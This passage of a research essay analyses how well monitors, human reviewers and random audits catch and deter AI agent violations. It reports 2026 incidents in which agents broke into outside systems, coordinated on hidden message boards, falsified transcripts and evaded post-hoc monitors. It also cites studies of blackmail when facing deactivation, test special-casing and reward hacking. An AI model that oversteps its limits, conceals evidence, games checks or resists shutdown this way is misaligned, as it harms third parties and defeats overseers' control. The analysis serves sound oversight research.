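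*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends concentrating monitoring on high-risk deployments, which raises the base rate of violations in the monitored traffic. Suppose 50 of the 100 violations occur in the riskiest 1% of trajectories. Monitoring only those trajectories, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, would catch 45 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That is no better than applying the strict cut-off to all traffic, and it leaves 99% of the traffic unmonitored. If 80 of the violations were in the riskiest 1%, it would catch 72. The benefit of concentrating monitoring therefore depends on knowing where violations happen and on agents not moving them elsewhere.

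### When innocent agents pay the penalty

So far, a false alarm has only wasted a reviewer's time. If nobody corrects it, an innocent agent pays the penalty. Let p be the chance that a defecting agent pays the sanction S, and q the chance that an honest agent does. The honest agent then loses qS on average, while a defector that keeps its gain g ends up with g − pS. Defection stops paying when

$$g - pS < -qS, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad (p-q)\,S > g.$$

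Suppose a violation gains an agent 10 and the sanction is 20. To deter violations, the probability of punishing a violator (p) must be at least 50% if honest agents are never punished. If one in ten honest agents is punished (q = 10%), the required p rises to 60%, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less to gain from behaving. If p and q are equal, no sanction deters violations. A larger sanction can make up for a smaller difference between p and q, but it also increases honest agents' average losses. At p = 50% and q = 10%, the sanction must exceed 25, and honest agents lose more than 2.5 each on average.

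This limits what a looser cut-off can achieve. Suppose the operator of the monitor in the table sanctioned every flag without review. With a false alarm rate of 1%, p − q would be 90 − 1, or 89 percentage points. Loosening the cut-off to a false alarm rate of 10% would leave the difference unchanged, at 99 − 10. It would therefore deter no better, while punishing 900,000 more innocent trajectories.

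The condition compares two choices open to a single agent, so it does not include the base rate. At q = 1% and a sanction of 20, wrongful punishment raises the required p only from 50% to 51%, but the operator would sanction 100,000 innocent trajectories and 90 guilty ones. An honest owner with 1,000 trajectories could expect ten wrongful sanctions, costing 200 in total. If a single flag meant expulsion, an honest agent would last about 100 trajectories on average. It would then have little future income to lose, so the threat of expulsion would deter it less.

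Economists studied a similar problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to limit output and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a rival cheats and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation.

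If the threatened price war is costly enough, no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still break out, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. In equilibrium, the firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to punish anyway, because excusing low prices would make cheating safe. The trigger price works like a monitor's cut-off, since a higher trigger catches more cheating but also starts more needless price wars.

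A platform would be in the same position if it knew that one of its agents had leaked a file but not which one, and suspended them all. The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem because its detector had access to each firm's exact output. Most operators of AI agents have less information than that but more than Green and Porter's firms, since they can open a trajectory and look for an innocent explanation. This lowers q more than it lowers p if the reviewers recognise real violations.

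### Reviewers who rarely see a real violation

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having volunteers search displays for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did.

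Later experiments found the effect with letters, moving images, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it also affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity probably does not explain all of those misses.

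Reviewers of AI agents could face even rarer targets than radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At a false alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one in 1,000 flags from the monitor in the table is a real violation. If reviewers missed 30% of the 90 violations it flagged, they would catch 63.

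Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only one increased detection of rare targets: inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling searchers whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that searchers had lowered their cut-off for reporting a target and were no better at telling targets from everything else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attribute most of the misses to another cause, wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If that also applies to reviewers of AI agents, shorter shifts may help more than instructions to be suspicious.

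Reviewing a transcript differs from searching a picture because the reviewer may have an explanation of why the monitor raised the flag, and can check the agent's claims against other records. There is little direct evidence on how well people review transcripts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault, so they missed defects that produced no visible error, yet they were confident. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review flags at AI companies. They report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

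Sending reviewers more flags can also make them less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies systems that pause an agent's risky actions until a person approves them. Each request uses up some of that person's attention and makes them more likely to approve automatically, so the safest policy does not send every action for approval. The same could happen with the monitor in the table. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real violations when the stricter cut-off sends them 1,000 flags, but only 50% when the looser one sends them 10,000. They would confirm about 41 of the 46 violations flagged with the stricter cut-off, but only 35 of the 70 flagged with the looser one.

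Computer security teams already work under this kind of pressure. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. Pistillo and colleagues note that at 50 transcripts a week, it would take about two years to clear a burst of 5,000 flags from a sudden incident. A company could presumably shorten this by moving more people to the task.

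### Whether more monitors solve the problem

Another answer to missed violations is to add a second monitor and investigate a flag from either one. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses have correlation ρ and each monitor has miss rate m, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of violations (m = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of violations. The second monitor then catches 45% of the violations that the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent.

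A second monitor also adds false alarms. Suppose both monitors have a false alarm rate of 1%, and their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5. Together they would flag about 1.5% of innocent trajectories and catch 94.5% of violations. The single monitor in the table would catch about 92.5% if its cut-off were lowered to produce the same number of false alarms. So 2.5 percentage points of the 4.5-point improvement come from accepting more false alarms, and only two come from the second monitor itself. If the monitors' errors were independent, the second monitor would contribute about five percentage points.

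Monitors built on the same model family may miss the same things for several reasons. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence partly by the components it shares with the system it audits, such as the underlying model, safety training data, tools and hosting. A malicious instruction hidden in a document may deceive both an agent and a monitor from the same family. Language models also tend to prefer text they would have written themselves. And if a shared tool cuts off a long file, both systems receive only the beginning.

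Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a model from reliability engineering in which a shared component sometimes makes every reviewer fail for the same reason. In their model, two monitors that each miss 10% and jointly miss 5.5% must share a blind spot covering about 5.3% of violations. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate to about 5.3%, and adding more could not reduce it below the share of violations in the blind spot.

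That floor is a worst case. The correlation between pairs of monitors is not enough to tell whether some violations are invisible to every monitor or just hard to spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two possibilities at a correlation of about 0.44. Nine reviewers would jointly miss 4.6% of faults if they shared a blind spot, but 0.9% if difficulty varied smoothly. Telling the two apart requires tests with at least three reviewers. The paper also estimates that an auditor from the same model family as the audited agent catches about 10% of what the agent missed, compared with 51% for an auditor from another vendor. These estimates also depend on assumed values, not measurements of real auditors.

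In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of language models that judge product labels, errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53 on average) than across families (0.34). If those correlations applied to two monitors that each miss 10% of violations, using monitors from different families would reduce the share of violations that both miss from 5.8% to 4.1%. That reduction is useful, but the rate would still be well above the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

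Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows that a diverse panel can be barely more accurate than its best member. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

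Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Model family may also matter less than it appears. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that an apparent family effect among monitors came largely from which families happened to include skilled monitors.

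A check that uses no language model avoids many of these shared weaknesses. For example, a program that compares an agent's network connections with a list of permitted addresses is unaffected by persuasive explanations in the transcript. It will still miss data sent through a permitted address and any connection missing from its logs. Human reviewers also share no components with an AI monitor, but some cases are hard for both. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

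## Violations by AI agents that were missed or found late in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents under their control had attacked real systems or real people. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask an agent to attack a practice target to see what it can do. The disclosures contain enough dates to show where detection failed. The delay in this table is the time from the first act to its discovery.

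| What the agents did | When | When someone found out | Who found out, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into outside systems during an Anthropic test | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators | 6 to 8 months |
| Broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic tests | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, by searching stored transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest |
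| Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission at OpenAI | From May 12 | About May 26 | An OpenAI team that noticed an agent doing it | About 2 weeks |
| Accessed a Medicare portal | June 18 | August | OpenAI, which told the government on September 10 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service | June 26 | June 27 (first alert), July 5 (access discovered) | OpenAI, from a security alert and then an outage | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to the discovery |
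| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16, traced to OpenAI on July 20 | Hugging Face, then both companies by comparing evidence | Up to 5 days, and 9 days to trace |
| Acted against real people and organisations during AISI tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | AISI's security team, from unusual outgoing data | Up to 3 days |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service in May, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By May 26, some agents had also used that service to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent both leaving messages and reaching the internet this way.

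On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the internal service brought it down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had internet access again. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11.

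A person or a security tool had noticed something wrong 46 days, 14 days and six days before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The failure on June 27 came after the flag, at a later step between the act and any sanction. That alert would count as a success in a catch rate, even though it did not stop the agents.

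Agents in a hacking test are expected to do things that look like hacking, so staff could easily have mistaken the alert for normal test behavior. Judging their decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A team had seen message board activity in May, more than a month earlier, and the responders to the June 27 alert had identified the board itself, but the company had not connected these findings.

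OpenAI later found that agents had earned rewards for forbidden shortcuts during training. It also found that agents probed the systems around them more and more often over one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion. A violation that nobody notices in training can therefore be rewarded, which makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

### Evidence held by different organisations

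Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 19 another OpenAI security alert went off, but it concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

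Hugging Face could see the damage, and OpenAI had the records of the agents that caused it. None of the OpenAI alerts described in the technical report came from the intrusion itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone after July 13, linking them to the intrusion might have depended on Hugging Face following up the server name.

By July 20 it was also too late to sanction many of the agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the runs had ended early on July 12. OpenAI could still act against the underlying model, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of it. The intrusion therefore counts as detected in time to sanction the model, but too late to sanction those copies of it.

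Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company notified the three affected organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, an agent published a malicious package in a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. The removal did not alert Anthropic or help anyone trace the package to the agent.

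Something similar happened during AISI's tests, when an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused, and the agent then edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer must therefore have challenged the agent publicly before AISI shut it down. Although the maintainer had good reason to suspect the code, they had little reason to think it came from a government test.

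Delay in sharing evidence also matters in the Medicare incident. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. The people who run a portal are usually best placed to check what an intruder did there, but they can't start until someone tells them about the intrusion.

### Activity outside coverage

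OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding did not cover the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. General security tools were running, but they look for unusual events on networks and servers, so the company learned about the agents' behaviour from side effects such as an outage. In October OpenAI disclosed that some workloads launched by agents had run without monitoring.

AISI had a similar gap when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the agents internet access but had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. On July 28, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one testing system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour.

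The alert concerned one system, but the staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Without the wider review, AISI would have had an incomplete picture of what its agents had done. This supports rereading an agent's earlier activity after it is first caught, and also reviewing other agents on the same task.

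Anthropic had kept its transcripts but had not reviewed them thoroughly. It began searching them on July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. By July 24 it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs in which an agent could have obtained internet access. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone undetected for about three months.

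Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Monitor coverage would not have been enough in every case. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the incidents, its live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. But the monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation.

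It was partly predictable where monitoring would have helped most. In the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. In several AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. It therefore makes sense to add monitoring to tasks that an agent cannot finish honestly, though some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

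### Rules that nobody had written down

To confirm a violation, a reviewer must compare the act with a rule. AISI's agents had internet access, and the institute acknowledged in its technical report, quoted by Out-Law, that nobody had "explicitly told" them what they could not do with it. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told agents that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's agents had it by mistake.

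An agent can break someone else's rules even when its own instructions don't cover the action. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions during AISI's tests violated its terms of service. Those terms give a reviewer a written standard to apply, but they don't settle who should be penalized. The testers had chosen to allow internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Penalizing the agent's developer might do little to change those choices.

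Anthropic's change of view about its own incidents shows how much a finding can depend on the standard used and the time available. On July 30, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. Its agents had repeatedly stated that the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

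Part of the new evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered information. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change the agent's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic judged that the other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

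These differences affect deterrence. An agent that believes a target is part of its assignment may not think it is risking a penalty, however reliable the monitor. With such an agent, stating the boundary clearly could prevent more violations than raising the catch rate. A clearer instruction might not be enough for an agent like Mythos 5, which carried on despite growing evidence that it was causing harm.

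### Conduct spread across many agents

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

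The agents divided up the work, so a single transcript could look much less serious than the attack as a whole. OpenAI's technical report describes one run in which the agent only read results that other agents had taken from Hugging Face and posted publicly. A monitor that saw only that transcript would see a download from a public page but no break-in. During AISI's tests, one agent left public offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

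But plenty of evidence was visible in single transcripts. One OpenAI agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might fall outside its task. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had grounds to flag the agent without knowing about any of the others. But it couldn't have seen that hundreds of agents were involved, which affects how urgently someone should respond. The team that noticed an agent using the message board in May faced the same problem.

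How detections are counted also matters more when groups are large. If OpenAI's discovery on July 20 counts as 700 detections instead of one, a single alert could sharply raise a company's detection rate, even if the company missed every smaller incident that month.

The investigators' figures are limited because they had to delegate much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record, but the falsified parts could still mislead a reviewer who has only the transcript.

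### What the incidents leave out

The table includes only the serious violations by agents in 2026 that came to light. It shows that detection can fail at several stages, but we can't calculate a detection rate from it because nobody knows how many violations went undiscovered.

Dividing the known incidents by the number of runs doesn't give a reliable general rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about 0.004% of the 141,006 it reviewed. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But every AISI agent had internet access, while Anthropic searched runs in which it believed an agent could have obtained access, and missed some runs in which the agent did have access. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. BTW Media adds that Anthropic's runs differed in model,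 configuration and date, and warns against using 141,006 as the basis for a general failure rate.

Even if the runs were comparable, these percentages would measure how often reviewers found a violation in a run, not what share of the violations they found. If AISI's reviewers had missed half of the runs with violations, the true share of such runs would be 16% instead of 8%, and readers couldn't tell from the count of ten.

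Known incidents also tend to be easier to find. Several caused an outage, sent unusual data or left a victim with evidence. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, a method poorly suited to finding an agent that faked a test result without leaving its sealed environment. A monitor would also have fewer chances to notice an agent that did this only once than 700 agents working for days.

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to the 481 million transcripts described earlier. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is some reassurance about break-ins of this kind. However, four known cases are a small test of the search, and the company knew what they looked like before it began. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time, if its misses were independent.

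The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because a list compiled in October can't include a July violation that takes a year to discover. In a table compiled at the end of July, the longest delay for an Anthropic incident would have been about three months. In August, Anthropic found the January incident, which raised the longest delay to at least six months.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI responded to its own incident by auditing past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. More searching can therefore make agents seem to be getting worse when their behaviour has not changed. A developer may report no incidents because its agents behaved well or because it did not search its records.

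## How agents respond to the chance of being caught

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a monitor can appear to get worse while agents start behaving better. In the earlier example of faked test results and hidden data transfers, this happened because penalties stopped only the violations the monitor could catch.

Agents may also change how they break a rule once they know they are being monitored. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that agents were substantially harder to catch when they knew about the monitor. So a catch rate measured before sanctions begin may not hold afterwards.

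### Concealment as a response to audits

The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this problem in their October 2026 working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* Market Business News describes their model, in which a provider sets an agent's objective, chooses when to inspect its actions through random audits, and can write a penalty for violations into the objective. The agent can follow an authorised path, or take an unauthorised one and choose how much effort to spend hiding it. Agents come in different types, so an audit that deters one may not deter another.

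Putting the penalty in the objective assumes that the agent minds the penalty, without establishing what an agent would mind losing.

In this model, more frequent audits lead some agents to stop violating, because the expected penalty now exceeds what they would gain. The agents that still violate put more effort into hiding, because they have more to lose from an audit.

A small example shows how the two effects combine. (The formula and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gans and Holden.) Let a be the share of runs that the provider audits, s the chance that an audit of a violating run finds the evidence, and e the amount the agent spends on concealment. With a gain of g and a penalty of S, a violation is worth

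$$g - a\,s\,S - e.$$

Suppose an audit succeeds with probability s = 1/(1 + e), where e is the amount the agent spends on concealment. Spending 1 halves the chance of success, and spending 3 cuts it to a quarter. When aS is at least 1, the agent does best by spending √(aS) − 1. The table applies this to 1,000 agents whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with a penalty of 100.

| Share of runs audited | Spent on concealment | Chance that an audit finds a violation | Agents that violate | Violators caught |
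|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 900 | 9 |
| 4% | 1 | 50% | 700 | 14 |
| 16% | 3 | 25% | 300 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 20% | 100 | 5 |
| 36% | – | – | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, the number of audits grows 25-fold and violations fall by almost 90%. The catch rate within audited runs also falls, from 100% to 20%, because agents hide their violations better. The detection rate therefore rises only from 1% to 5%.

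The number of violators caught first rises and then falls, so it doesn't reliably show how many agents are violating. In the fourth row, the provider audits 250 runs and finds five violations. It would also find five if only 20 agents were violating and every audit succeeded. To tell these cases apart, the provider needs to measure separately how often its audits succeed. That measurement would be too high if agents hid their violations better than the test cases do.

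An audit policy can work well and still leave a few violations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who can either improve their qualifications or fake them, and who know how often an institution checks. In one example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, while faking an asset report costs 0.2 and being caught costs another 2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes the report. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Because audits cost money and applicants differ in how much they lose when caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them from faking.

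### When rare audits can deter everyone

Gans and Holden find that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can set a strong enough penalty.

The condition on evidence fails most obviously when the agent writes the only record of its own actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails while an independent gateway shows four. Without the gateway, an auditor would see the same three entries whether or not the agent had sent the fourth email, however carefully they read the log.

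In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested a scripted agent that broke a rule and then altered the transcript stored in its own workspace. A simple automated judge that read this transcript missed the violation, but a signed log outside the agent's reach still contained it. Ghosh also gave a real model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same opportunity to alter its transcript in 40 runs, and it never did. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. Sonnet also showed no sign of having noticed the opportunity, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it were trying to hide something. Some agents in the July incident did falsify parts of their records.

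If the provider audits 20% of runs and the agent can tell which, it can defect safely in the other 80%, however large the penalty. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) states that nothing the agent sees before it commits to an action may depend on whether the provider has chosen that action for an audit. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to choose which actions to audit after the agent has taken them. An audit chosen then can still lead to a penalty, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

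There is only limited evidence that current models exploit knowledge of when they are being audited. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini an audit notice in some runs and planted an instruction to hold back from a violation when the notice appeared. The model attempted the violation only 7.5 percentage points more often without the notice than with it. They did not establish that a model would hold back in response to a notice without being instructed to.

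Hiding from an AI whether a task is a test can also help the provider. In the theory Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) present in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, this can expose a misaligned agent. It can also discipline one, because an agent that can't rule out a test has a reason to behave well on every task.

The last condition, on penalties, involves Becker's trade-off between probability and severity, which concealment makes steeper. In the example above, a 1% audit rate would deter all 1,000 agents only if the penalty were about 3,025, roughly 300 times the largest gain, compared with 1,000 without concealment. A provider may be able to use either penalty in a training objective, but few owners could pay a fine that large.

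Even an unlimited penalty fails if an agent can erase all the evidence with little loss to itself. Suppose an agent loses 2 by erasing everything. It then never loses more than 2 by violating, so the 800 agents that gain more than 2 from a violation would still violate even if the provider audited every run. Gans and Holden therefore discuss other measures: reducing the benefit of violations, making concealment harder, and giving credit to an agent that stops or discloses a problem.

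Rewarding agents for stopping matters most when a task has no honest solution. If an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing the task and nothing otherwise, giving up and being caught cheating both earn nothing, so cheating is worth trying at any detection rate below 100%. If the provider also gives a reward of 3 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, cheating is worthwhile only when 10(1 − p) exceeds 3, where p is the detection rate. A detection rate of 70% therefore removes the incentive to cheat. Adding this reward may be easier than raising the detection rate from 70% to nearly 100%, though the provider then has to check that agents don't report solvable tasks as impossible.

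### Telling an agent how likely an audit is

Gans and Holden's results concern agents that calculate. To test whether real models respond to a probability, researchers can state one in the prompt. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 ICML workshop study, did this with Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1. It used a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which a model facing deactivation can blackmail the person responsible. The prompt gave the chance of an audit as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%.

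Harmful behaviour declined as the stated probability of an audit rose, with reductions of 18 to 49 percentage points across the models. The models also discussed this probability more in their written reasoning as it increased. We would expect this pattern if the chance of being caught deterred them. If they had only been obeying a reminder that somebody cared about the rules, a 5% chance of an audit might have worked about as well as a 95% chance.

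But a higher stated audit rate may also remind the model more strongly of the rule. An operator who audits 95% of runs presumably takes the rule more seriously than one who audits 5%, and a model could respond to that without weighing what it would lose if caught. A stated rate of zero may encourage misconduct by implying that nobody will check, so a reduction measured from zero could overstate how much adding an audit notice to an ordinary prompt reduces misconduct.

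Another possible explanation is that mentioning audits makes the scenario look like a test. The researchers checked this with a version that explicitly called the situation a behavioural evaluation. Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did under a high audit probability, R1 improved somewhat, and Opus 4 hardly changed. Recognising a test could therefore explain most of Sonnet 4's response to audits, but it is a poor explanation for Opus 4's.

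The study told models that misconduct would lead to layoffs in an engineering team or the deactivation of other agents. Neither warning had a consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the consequences. This suggests that they gave little weight to harm to others in this scenario, but leaves open whether they would respond to a larger penalty on themselves. A direct test of deterrence would vary that penalty while holding the audit probability fixed.

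Ghosh's main experiment makes the reminder explanation more plausible. No correct program could pass the visible tests in its programming tasks, so every pass was a cheat. Sonnet 5.5 cheated by adding code that handled the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt and reran the same 60 tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
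| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Of the four sentences, the one that mentioned no observer worked best, and none measurably reduced honest work on ordinary versions of the tasks. Ghosh notes that the data cannot separate the effect of expecting detection from the effect of being reminded of the rule. A warning about a reviewer who looks for cheating also tells the agent that cheating is forbidden.

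In another experiment, Ghosh offered Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. An agent that held back only because it was being recorded should have cheated more with this tool available. Sonnet cheated on four of 60 tasks with the tool and six without it, compared with 24 when the prompt did not mention recording. It did not use the extra tool to write any of the four cheats.

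This is evidence against the idea that agents simply calculate their chance of being caught, but it isn't decisive. The experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half the size of the original effect. The cheating code also ended up in the submitted program whichever tool wrote it, so an agent that expected someone to read the program had little to gain from using the unrecorded tool.

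### Penalties during training

The researchers varied only what the model read about audits, so these prompts worked without any actual punishment. Training experiments instead apply real penalties to a model that may know nothing about the audit rate. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if cheating scores badly often enough, it becomes less common whether or not the model thinks about being caught.

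In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with two checks. The first took few resources but could be fooled by a model, and the second was reliable but took too many resources to run on every output. A "hack" is an output that passes the first check and fails the second. The researchers ran the reliable check on a share of the outputs that passed the first and penalised any hacks they found. They used two sets of tasks and started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their attempts.

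| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passing outputs audited | 33% | 28% |
| Score for passing the cheap check | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Score for an honest failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score for a hack that an audit catches | −2.5 | −0.8 |

Random audits failed to prevent hacking in LeetCode. When the researchers audited single outputs at random, models hacked in 46% to 56% of attempts near the end of training, about twice the starting rate. When they audited randomly chosen groups of attempts, models still hacked in 36% to 52% of attempts. Group audits also failed in the only Countdown-Code run that used them.

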